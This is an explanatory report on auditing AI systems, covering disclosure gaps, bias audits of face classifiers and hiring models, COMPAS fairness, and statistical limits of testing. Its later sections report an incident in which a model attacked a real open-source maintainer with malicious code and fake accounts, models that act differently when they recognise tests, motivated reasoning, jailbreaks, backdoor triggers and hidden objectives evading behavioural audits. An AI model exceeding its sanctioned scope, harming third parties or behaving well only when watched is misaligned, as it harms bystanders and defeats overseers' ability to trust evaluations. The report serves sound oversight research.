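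Public documentation for large language models tends to lack detail about test methods and training data. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined what 13 companies disclose about their main models. The companies published many test results, but often too little about their methods for an outsider to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. Without that information, an auditor can't tell whether a model scored well because of its ability or because it had already seen the answers. A company may well keep better records than it publishes, so an auditor with outside-the-box access can sometimes find the missing details.

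### How complete are published documents?

Researchers usually study documentation on a large scale using Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of the models there had a model card. The median card was 238 words long, which is hardly enough to describe a model's data, tests and limitations. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 cards, found that heavily downloaded models had noticeably longer ones.

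Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, examined the documentation of the 97,940 models, out of almost three million, that had more than 100 downloads. They used a program to convert each model's page into a "bill of materials", a machine-readable inventory of its data, licence and other particulars. The program found a licence for 73% of the models and named datasets for 39%, but limitations for only 17% and safety risks for only 10%. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100.

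These figures may be too low, because the program can miss information that a person would find. A few fields came out empty for every model, which could easily be due to an error in the program. But samples read more closely also have gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that over 90% described the model's architecture and test metrics, while only about 20% covered interpretability.

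The Foundation Model Transparency Index shows roughly how the transparency of large companies has changed. Each edition scores companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose the sources of their data.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Public material |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports from the companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | Reports from seven companies, researchers' searches for six |

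The averages aren't strictly comparable, because the 2025 edition changed many indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But scores also fell for companies that were in both editions. OpenAI dropped 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, while Amazon dropped only 2 and Anthropic 5. The new indicators may explain some of this. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, retreated more clearly. It published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions for the 2024 edition but withheld them in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, so the difficulty of disclosure can't fully explain the low scores.

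Reports on evaluations also have gaps. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and 2025, from 0 to 2 under each heading of their audit card. The averages were 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the developer chose and paid the evaluators. Many readers would learn that a model had passed a test, but not whether the testers could see more than its outputs or depended on the developer for income.

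### The trouble with complete forms

Critics often say that documentation rewards form-filling, and there is some evidence for this. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) collected cards for the 10,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in October 2023 and found that most were incomplete and some were barely altered copies of other cards. In the bills of materials that Erfan and colleagues generated, almost every model had an entry in the description field, but only 211 of the 97,940 entries had any real content, and the rest were placeholders. The program that generated the bills may be partly to blame, but a reviewer who only counted filled fields would have rated nearly all of them complete.

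Scores for completeness can make this worse. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which presents a system for summarising published test results, warns that developers may treat a high completeness score as proof of a rigorous evaluation. It also acknowledges that an accurate entry can pass an automatic check while leaving out the most important information. Staufer and colleagues make clear that audit-card scores have a similar limit, since a report gets full marks under "review" if it openly admits that nobody reviewed the methods and justifies this. That is reasonable for a score that measures openness rather than quality.

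Documentation is still useful in ways that tests aren't. It helps establish who is responsible, because an engineer who has signed and dated a test report can't easily deny having seen the result. It also makes later audits possible, since a test in 2028 can't reveal which model, prompts and cut-offs the company was using in 2026. Asking for documents can also bring out new information. Wan and colleagues report that, for the 2024 transparency index, companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators.

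The criticism therefore applies most to documents that nobody intends to check. How far it applies also seems to depend on what the form requires. A company can answer "Describe your commitment to fairness" with a paragraph copied from any other company, but if the form requires a run number, a file version and a signature, an auditor can look them up.

### Existence, consistency and truth

An auditor can check that a document exists, that it agrees with other documents, or that it is true. A checklist is enough to confirm that a document exists. Checking that documents agree takes more reading. For example, the 91% on the lender's card should match the raw results of run 118, and a token limit on a system card should match the settings used in the run. But documents can agree and all be wrong, for instance because one person wrote them from the same mistaken assumption. To establish that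 they are true, the auditor needs evidence from outside the documents.

Kim and colleagues borrow a related distinction from business accounting, between reviewing a company's records and examining the process that produces them. The process affects how far the auditor can generalise from the records checked. If software copies every test result into the report, an auditor who finds ten figures correct has fair reason to trust the eleventh. But if employees choose which results to enter, they may have left some out, even if all ten figures are correct.

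An auditor can check the documentation directly by rerunning some of the developer's tests. Suppose a developer has 400 test reports, of which 20 are wrong. An auditor who reruns 30 at random has about an 80% chance of picking at least one of the 20. If only one report is wrong, the chance is 30 in 400, or 7.5%. Since a random sample will probably miss a single false report, even though it can detect widespread carelessness, it makes sense to add the few tests on which the main conclusions depend. The auditor should choose the sample and repeat each test several times, because language models often give different answers to the same prompt. Reruns can't reveal tests that the developer ran but never reported.

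Interviews can help with those. Before showing the published card to the engineers who ran the tests, an auditor can ask them which results surprised them or which tests they abandoned. If their accounts differ from the card, the auditor knows which records to request next. Staff may forget or protect their employer, so interviews are usually better as leads than as proof. Regulators can apply more pressure. For the systems the AI Office supervises, the European Union's July regulation allows it to enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to keep its documents. The office can also fine companies that supply false or misleading information.

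Somebody may also have edited old records. A tamper-evident log uses hashes to reveal such edits. A hash is a short code that a standard formula computes from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. In one common design, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If somebody changes an old test result, that entry's hash no longer matches the copy in the next entry. The company could still recompute every later entry, so it also needs to give the latest hash to an outsider from time to time.

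Erfan and colleagues describe several research systems built on such ideas. AIBoMGen creates signed records, including hashes of the data, while a model is training. Atlas combines a public log with areas of a processor that outsiders can't easily tamper with. These systems can show that a record hasn't changed since it was made, and in some cases that a particular program produced it. But the training data could still have wrong labels, and an embarrassing test could have gone unlogged.

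### Is the audited model the deployed one?

Even a true report is of little use to the public if it describes a different model from the one customers use. An auditor who has the weights can run a simple check by computing a hash of the audited file and comparing it with the hash of the file on the company's servers. If the hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical. But it is hard to confirm that the second hash came from the servers that answer customers, since an employee could compute it from a copy of the audited file.

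Hardware attestation is meant to close this gap. A chip with a built-in secret key signs a statement of which software or model it has loaded, and the auditor checks the signature. The auditor must then trust the chip's manufacturer and know that customers' requests go to that chip and not to another machine. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that audits able to rule out serious deception by the leading AI companies were not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

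An auditor without access to the servers can compare the public service's behaviour with that of the audited model. Suppose the audited model answers "yes" to an ambiguous question 70% of the time, and the previous version does so 40% of the time. If the auditor puts the question to the public service 200 times and gets 139 yeses, the service is very unlikely to be running the previous version. The auditor should use ordinary customer accounts, because a company that recognised the auditor's account could send its requests to a different model.

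A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the company may have replaced the model or its configuration may only have drifted. Even when the answers to a few hundred questions match closely, small changes to the weights may have affected other answers. To rule out such changes, the auditor needs the hash, along with a separate record of the prompts, filters and tools in use.

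## What can an auditor measure from outside the system?

An auditor with only black-box access can still test the finished system directly, which is why Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least this much access. They add that the same test still works after the developer rebuilds the model, and that software is easier to test this way than people. Recruiters who know about an audit can hide their preferences, and few would agree to judge thousands of invented applications.

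Auditors use six main methods.

| Method | What the auditor can attribute to the system | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled test set | Error rates on the set, overall and by group | Wrong labels or untypical examples |
| Paired inputs | The effect of changing one attribute, on the inputs tested | The change alters something else too |
| Automated questioning of a language model | How often it gives certain answers to a set of prompts | Answers depend on the wording and settings |
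| Scraping | What the system returned to certain queries at a certain time | Other things differ between queries, so causes are unclear |
| Simulated users | Different treatment of accounts with different profiles | The accounts don't behave like real people |
| Data donated by real users | What those users received | Volunteers are untypical, and their own behaviour affects what they see |

### How many cases are enough?

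Suppose a company's screening tool selects 30% of male applicants and 24% of female applicants. The adverse impact ratio is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80, which just passes the four-fifths rule. New York City's law on hiring tools relies on ratios like this. Because the rates come from a limited number of applicants, part of the gap could be due to chance.

Auditors usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For two rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ people, the interval for the difference is approximately

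(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂].

With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, this gives 6 ± 3.9, or about 2 to 10 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. With 100 of each, the interval runs from about −6 to 18 points. The tool might favour men heavily or women slightly, so the audit can't show whether it favours either group.

Even with 1,000 people per group, the ratio's 95% interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.93. The auditor can be fairly confident that the tool selects women less often, but can't tell whether the true ratio is above or below 0.80. With 100 people per group, if the tool had selected 23 women instead of 24, the ratio would have been 0.77 and the company would have failed.

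Larger samples narrow the confidence interval, but halving its width takes four times as many people, which is often impossible for small groups, such as older applicants from one ethnic minority. The interval also covers only uncertainty due to chance. If many women left the question about sex blank, and the tool treated them differently from the women who answered it, adding applicants wouldn't correct the result.

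### Gender Shades

An auditor can run a labelled test set, meaning examples with known answers, through the system and count the errors for each group. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a famous early case, tested three commercial programs that classified a photographed face as male or female. The tests took place in April and May 2017 and covered programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which called its product Face++.

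The researchers found that 79.6% of the people in one existing collection of faces and 86.2% in another had lighter skin, so they built their own from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had many women in parliament, and their populations were near opposite ends of the range of skin colours. A dermatologist assigned each person to one of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They took each person's gender from names, titles and appearance.

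| Program | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

*Error rates in 2017*

A customer who saw only the overall figures could not have known that two of the programs misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women. Separate figures for sex and for skin type would have shown part of the problem, but not how concentrated the errors were among darker-skinned women, who made up 21.3% of the test set but well over half of each program's errors.

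The African parliaments' photographs were generally of lower quality than the European ones, which might have affected the results. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where the photographs were consistent and of good resolution, and the members included 91 lighter-skinned and 346 darker-skinned people. The pattern remained, with Microsoft's program misclassifying 23.8% of the darker-skinned South African women and none of the other South African members. Differences between countries' photographs couldn't fully explain the results. But the researchers didn't conclude that skin colour itself caused the errors, because darker skin might go together with face shapes or styles of appearance that were rare in the training data, which none of the companies had described.

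Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 points. Microsoft said it had expanded its training and test data, started collecting more varied images and improved the classifier, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft retrains facial recognition AI to better recognize gender across skin tones*.

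Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, and found error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women. This suggests that public naming pushed the other three companies to improve. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Amazon and Kairos had no 2017 results and might also have been improving. The test photographs were also public by then, so a company could have tuned its program to them. Testing the new versions on a fresh set of faces would have shown how far the improvement extended. The two audits describe products from 2017 and 2018, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

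### Language models as recruiters

Correspondence studies of employers are easy to adapt to language models. The auditor writes an application, copies it under a different name, gives both versions to the model with the same instructions, and repeats this for many jobs and names. Because the two versions differ only in the name, differences in qualifications can't explain a gap in how the model treats them.

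Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with 14 language models. They used about 6,000 real American entry-level job ads and wrote four pairs of applications for each, 24,024 pairs in all. One application in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero.

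Only pairs with different answers contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 pairs. The answer was yes only for the white name in 953 of these and only for the Black name in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names, with a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43. For comparison, an earlier field experiment with about 83,000 applications to large American employers found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction.

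Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four had no clear gap. If no model were biased, an auditor running 14 independent tests at the usual 5% level would still have about an even chance of at least one false alarm. After a correction for this, seven of the nine results remained significant. In a comparison of male and female names, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, whereas ten of the twelve newer models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

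Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, got a rather different result when they asked models to estimate salaries. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and gave them to five models, including GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4o-mini. Each model played both an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions than for the female ones.

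However, the male and female versions also differed in title, pronouns and gender-stereotyped descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. To separate the effect of the descriptions, the researchers ran another experiment on 300 résumés with four of the models. When the descriptions were the same, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three models playing the ordinary recruiter, but in only one playing the senior expert. Male-coded descriptions raised it in all eight combinations of model and role. Where name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. Much of the main result therefore came from how the résumé described the person.

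The two audits don't contradict each other. They used different prompts and mostly different models, and a model might favour women for interviews while estimating lower salaries for them. But an employer who read only one audit could easily and wrongly conclude that the bias always goes in the same direction.

Audit results also depend on the wording around the application. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that, in tests of six models, job advertisements that stressed stereotypically masculine traits lowered the scores of female candidates, and wording that stressed cooperation partly reversed this. Keita and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which adding realistic context to the prompts produced gaps of up to 12 points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates. That is four times the largest racial gap in Gao and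 colleagues' audit, so tests with short artificial prompts may poorly predict what happens in a real hiring system.

A changed name may suggest a different class or nationality as well as a different race, and a model may break a rare name into more tokens. An auditor can reduce these problems by using many names and several prompt templates. The auditor can also submit some identical applications twice and make a few irrelevant edits, such as changing the order of two hobbies. If the answer changes as often in these checks as it does when the name changes, the measured effect of race may be mostly noise.

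In both audits, software asked the models a fixed set of questions. An auditor can instead have another language model write the questions and follow up on the answers. This may uncover behaviour that nobody thought to look for, but the questions no longer form a defined sample. The auditor can report that a behaviour occurred, but will have trouble estimating how often it would occur in ordinary use.

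### Feeds and search results

Online platforms are harder to test because what they show depends on the user's history and location and on the time of day. Of the 62 audits reviewed in *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), 30 used scraping, 16 recruited real users and 12 used simulated ones.

In a scraping audit, a program sends queries or requests web pages and saves what comes back. Sandvig and colleagues give the example of a journalist who requested Netflix pages one after another and found 76,897 film categories. Scraping suits questions about publicly visible material, such as whether a search engine puts its own services first. It is less useful for explaining why results differ. If two searches a month apart give different results, the algorithm may have changed, or new pages may have appeared. The program may also receive results that a logged-in user never would.

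Auditors control more of the user's history when they simulate the users. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users to study advertising to teenagers on TikTok. The EU's Digital Services Act bans platforms from targeting advertisements at minors by profiling them, but it defines an advertisement as something the platform is paid to promote. This definition excludes videos for which a company pays an influencer directly.

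The researchers set up pairs of accounts, one registered to someone aged 16 or 17 and the other to someone aged 20 or 21. Both accounts in a pair had the same gender, location in Germany and interest (beauty, fitness or gaming). On the first day, software searched for videos on that topic, then watched, liked and bookmarked them. For ten days in December 2025, the paired accounts then viewed their feeds at the same time for an hour a day, watching videos on their topic and skipping the rest. An AI model sorted the 7,095 videos into paid advertisements, labelled promotions, unlabelled promotions and other videos.

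The adult fitness account received 301 paid advertisements, and the teenage one received none. But the teenage account received 45 other promotional videos, of which 40 were about fitness. Only 10 of the 192 promotional videos shown to the other two teenage accounts were about fitness. The beauty and gaming accounts had similar patterns, so the promotions that teenagers saw closely followed their interests. TikTok's feed matches videos of all kinds to users' interests, so this doesn't mean that it targets promotions in particular.

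The main weakness is that the audit used only one account for each combination of age and interest, so the auditors could not check an odd result against a second account. New accounts with a single interest are also unlike most teenagers' accounts. The model sorted videos by type reasonably well. Two researchers checked 113 videos and agreed with it on about 90% of them. The auditors had dropped a fourth pair of accounts, set up to focus on politics, partly because the model sorted those videos badly.

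Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok's paid advertising complied with the ban, but their evidence is thin. Three of the seven paid advertisements shown to the teenage gaming account were about gaming, compared with two of the 21 shown to the other teenage accounts. The difference was statistically significant, but they consider the numbers too small for a reliable conclusion. If so, the numbers are also too small to rule out profiling.

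Auditors can avoid relying on artificial users by asking real ones to share what they saw. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023) did this to measure how much election misinformation appeared in real people's YouTube searches and recommendations. Collecting the data automatically, for example through a browser extension, is better than asking people to remember. But people who volunteer may differ from those who don't, especially on sensitive subjects such as health or money. It is also hard to separate the system's influence from the user's. If older volunteers see more misinformation, the algorithm may treat them differently, or they may search for different things. Simulated users can help answer that question, but donated data is better for measuring how common the problem is among real people.

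The law also affects which methods auditors choose. In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues reported that one of them had received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal under American computer crime law. Solarova and colleagues say that the Digital Services Act permits research like theirs into systemic risks, even if that research breaks a platform's terms of service.

### Why both sides were right about COMPAS

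In the dispute over COMPAS, the reoffending tool used in American courts, both sides had made correct measurements. Let Y = 1 if a defendant goes on to reoffend and Y = 0 if not. ProPublica compared false positive rates, the share of people labelled high-risk among those who did not reoffend. Its criterion was

P(high-risk | Y = 0, Black) = P(high-risk | Y = 0, white).

The developer's criterion was calibration, which requires for every score s that

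P(Y = 1 | score = s, Black) = P(Y = 1 | score = s, white).

Both seem reasonable, but they conflict when the groups have different base rates (the share of people who reoffend). Suppose a simpler tool has two scores. In both groups, 60% of people with a "high" score reoffend and 20% of people with a "low" score do, so the tool is calibrated. The base rate is 40% in group A and 30% in group B.

| Per 1,000 defendants | Group A | Group B |
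|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 400 | 300 |
| Scored high | 500 | 250 |
| Scored high but don't reoffend | 200 | 100 |
| Don't reoffend, whatever their score | 600 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200 / 600 = 33% | 100 / 700 = 14% |

The scores mean the same thing in both groups, so group A can have more reoffenders only if more of its members score high. Since 40% of the people who score high don't reoffend, group A also has more false positives. The false positive rate divides these by the number of non-reoffenders, which is smaller in group A, so the gap in rates is even wider.

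The same reasoning works for any numbers. If a share v of high scorers and a share w of low scorers reoffend, and the base rate is p, then the share of the group that scores high must be (p − w)/(v − w). The false positive rate is therefore

(1 − v)(p − w) / [(v − w)(1 − p)],

which rises with p unless v = 1. The two criteria can both hold only if the base rates are equal or everyone with a high score reoffends. A scale with more scores leaves some room to equalise error rates at one cut-off. But even then, a calibrated score can't have equal averages across groups for both reoffenders and non-reoffenders, unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

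A court could reduce group A's false positive rate to 14% by moving people from "high" to "low". But if the tool can't distinguish between people with the same score, the court would have to move about 171 reoffenders along with the 114 non-reoffenders. About 35% of group A's low scorers would then reoffend, compared with 20% of group B's, so a judge could no longer read the score the same way for both groups.

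The COMPAS dispute was about which kind of unfairness matters more, so more data wouldn't have resolved it. Defendants who wouldn't have reoffended care about false positives, and judges need calibration to interpret the scores. Vadlamani and colleagues conclude from this that an audit needs a clear specification of fairness. It makes sense to choose a definition before seeing the results, or at least to report both measures. The base rates also deserve scrutiny, because court records show arrests, not offences. If the police arrest members of one group more readily, that group's recorded base rate will be too high.

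### From a measured gap to its cause

Black-box tests measure rates and disparities well on inputs the auditor chooses, but they are less able to explain them. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the social network's published code, makes this point about most platform audits. Gao and colleagues suggest that the change in racial bias between GPT-3.5-turbo and later models came from post-training, when developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text. That is plausible, but the newer models also differ in size and original training data, and yes-or-no answers can't separate these causes. To test the explanation, an auditor would want copies of one model saved before and after post-training.

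The remedy depends on the cause. If a hiring model gives women lower scores because of the wording of the job advertisement, the employer can rewrite the advertisement. If the cause is in the model's training, the employer may need a different model.

Results also may not carry over to other inputs or settings. Gao and colleagues tested only entry-level jobs and only Black and white names, so their figures are weak evidence about senior posts or Arab applicants. They also turned off the step-by-step reasoning that some newer models can do before answering, which an employer might well leave on.

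Results also don't carry over reliably from one model version to another. The gap was 2.12 points in favour of white names for GPT-3.5-turbo, then 0.61 points in favour of Black names for GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024. For GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, it was 0.14 points in favour of Black names, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The last result doesn't establish that GPT-5.4-mini is free of racial bias in hiring, because it covers only one prompt, one set of jobs and one group of settings.

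## Can testing show that a harmful behaviour is absent?

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 3,000 medical questions and never gets a dangerous answer. The auditor can estimate an upper limit on how often the chatbot gives one, but can't conclude that it never does.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

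(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher rate, the auditor would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. For 3,000 clean tests the bound is 0.1%. If people ask the chatbot ten million medical questions a day, that still allows 10,000 dangerous answers a day. To bring the bound down to one a day, the auditor would need 30 million clean tests.

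The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, and the true rate may well be zero. But no number of tests without a failure can bring the bound to zero, and a single failure in n tests raises it to about 4.7/n.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula applies only if the tests are independent. If the auditor wrote 30 questions and reworded each one 100 times, and the chatbot's answer depends mostly on the underlying question, the auditor has closer to 30 tests than 3,000, and the bound is about 10%. The auditor also has to recognise failures. If the doctor or program marking the answers catches only 80% of the dangerous ones, the bound for 3,000 independent tests rises from 0.1% to 0.125%.

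A bigger problem is that test questions are rarely a random sample of real use. Suppose all 3,000 were in English, 2% of real users write in another language, and the chatbot always fails in that language. The overall failure rate is then at least 2%, 20 times the supposed bound, and testing more English questions wouldn't reveal it.

Some failures need a rare trigger, such as an unusual combination of drugs. If a trigger comes up in one conversation in a million, 3,000 random tests have about a 0.3% chance of including it, but a system that handles ten million conversations a day will encounter it about ten times daily. This is consistent with the bound, which allows for far more failures. How often the trigger comes up in ordinary conversations is irrelevant if someone can produce the trigger at will, as an attacker can after planting a secret trigger phrase in the training data.

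Users who search for failures can also find ones that testing missed. If one attempt to get round a chatbot's safeguards (a "jailbreak") has a 0.1% chance of working, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then share the prompt that worked. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out that jailbreak success depends on the assumed attacker, the number of attempts, the defences and whoever judges the result. They want evaluators to fix the number of attempts in advance and report it. An auditor could then defend a claim such as "attackers of this kind failed in 1,000 attempts", which is narrower than "users can't jailbreak the chatbot".

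### When a model recognises the test

In principle, auditors can deal with all of these problems by choosing better inputs. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to deal with because the same input may produce one behaviour in a test and another in use. To carry a result from test to deployment, an auditor has to assume that

P(failure | input, test) = P(failure | input, deployment).

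Tests often contain clues that they are tests, such as an implausible scenario or a company with no history. Suppose a model recognises 90% of the 3,000 tests and always behaves safely when it does. The auditor can then use only the other 300 to learn how it behaves when it sees no sign of a test, so the bound on the rate of harmful behaviour in those conditions is 1%. If the model recognises every test, the auditor can't set a bound for those conditions, however many tests they run. This can happen without the model scheming, because training may have made it more careful with prompts that look like safety exercises.

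The auditor usually doesn't know which tests the model recognised. One source of evidence is the chain of thought, the working that many models write out before they answer, but a model can recognise a test without writing so. (Researchers also look for signs of recognition in activations.)

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has been cautious about tests that find no harmful behaviour. In 2025, AISI found no cases in which three Anthropic models sabotaged safety research, but noted that its tests could miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success. In April 2026, AISI wrote that its results for newer models couldn't show that models would never undermine such research, because it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and the models might have recognised the evaluation and behaved differently.

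### AISI's July 2026 incident

That summer, one of AISI's own tests produced a serious failure. The test challenged models to hack into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, the institute ran it 122 times across seven models, with open internet access and with the developers' filters against hacking turned off. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

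In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. In some runs, a badly configured prompt had made the challenge appear unsolvable within the intended limits, but the model also took unsanctioned actions in runs where it was correctly instructed. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough, so it was in effect relying on a claim that harmful behaviour was absent after that claim had stopped being valid.

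Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated "personas". To find out how much this mattered, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (AISI, October 2026). On long tasks, software periodically summarises a model's earlier work, and the model continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet.

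The researchers gave the model each edited summary, then either let it resume the task or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. Another AI model made up the responses to the tested model's actions, so nothing reached the real internet. The researchers ran the resumed task 25 times at each of nine levels of editing, from no additions to all 16. They counted a run as an attack if the model harmed the maintainer, tried to, or prepared to.

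With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25. Even 25 runs without an attack would have been weak evidence that the behaviour was absent, since the attack rate could still have been as high as about 11%.

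Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question, and only three models showed a clear gap when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

### What the replays could show about motive

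The researchers changed only the information, so they could measure its effect on the model's behaviour. They had less evidence about its motive. They suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it leaned towards conclusions that would let it finish the task. For example, it often took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

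This is suggestive, but a model that had settled on a wrong belief early might also defend it with one-sided arguments. Järviniemi and colleagues say their evidence about causes is fairly indirect. They suspect that training rewarded reasoning that helped complete tasks, whether or not it was sound, but they didn't have details of the training. They also relied heavily on the model's own chain of thought and answers, and had no clear way to verify either.

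### Two zeros that mean different things

The researchers then tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges, running each challenge two to five times per model. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise, and the main reason in its chain of thought when it did not.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not proceeding |
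|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

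Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 made no attempts in testing, so the 3/n rule puts upper bounds of 1% and 0.6% on their attempt rates. Both bounds are too low if repeated runs of one challenge tend to go the same way. Counting each challenge once gives a safer bound of 3% for both models.

The two zeros also differ in how reassuring they are. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, so it might attack in a setting with fewer obstacles. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, which is more reassuring. But the newer Anthropic models suspected much more often that they were in a test of their alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend). Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, although it identified the purpose in 45% of cases when the researchers asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore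 can't tell how much the newer models had improved and how much they had become better at recognising the test.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the responses to its actions were fabricated, and it might be more careful on the real internet. The researchers still recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence when a model claims to be in a simulation. Mythos 5 made that claim about real people, and OpenAI has found signs of the same belief in 0.76% of its internal traffic. A clean result is not comparable evidence of good behaviour if the model recognised the test.

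### The case against behavioural evidence

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a position paper from May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu argue more generally that behavioural tests cannot rule out a hidden objective, an aim that a model conceals whenever somebody tests it. If the concealment works, the model leaves the same behavioural record as one without such an aim, so the auditor cannot use that record to tell them apart.

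Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, makes the point precisely. For a clean record R,

P(hidden | R) / P(none | R) = [P(R | hidden) / P(R | none)] × [P(hidden) / P(none)].

If both models are certain to produce R, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the tests provide no evidence either way. In that case, an auditor who initially thought there was a 1% chance of a hidden objective should still think so after a million clean tests.

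The argument depends on how well a model can conceal its aim. If it reveals the aim in one test in 1,000, it has only about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent tests, and passing them all should reduce the suspicion from 1% to about 0.05%. Behavioural evidence can therefore count against clumsy concealment. But the auditor would need to know how often the model reveals its aim, and ordinary tests can't show this if it never does so.

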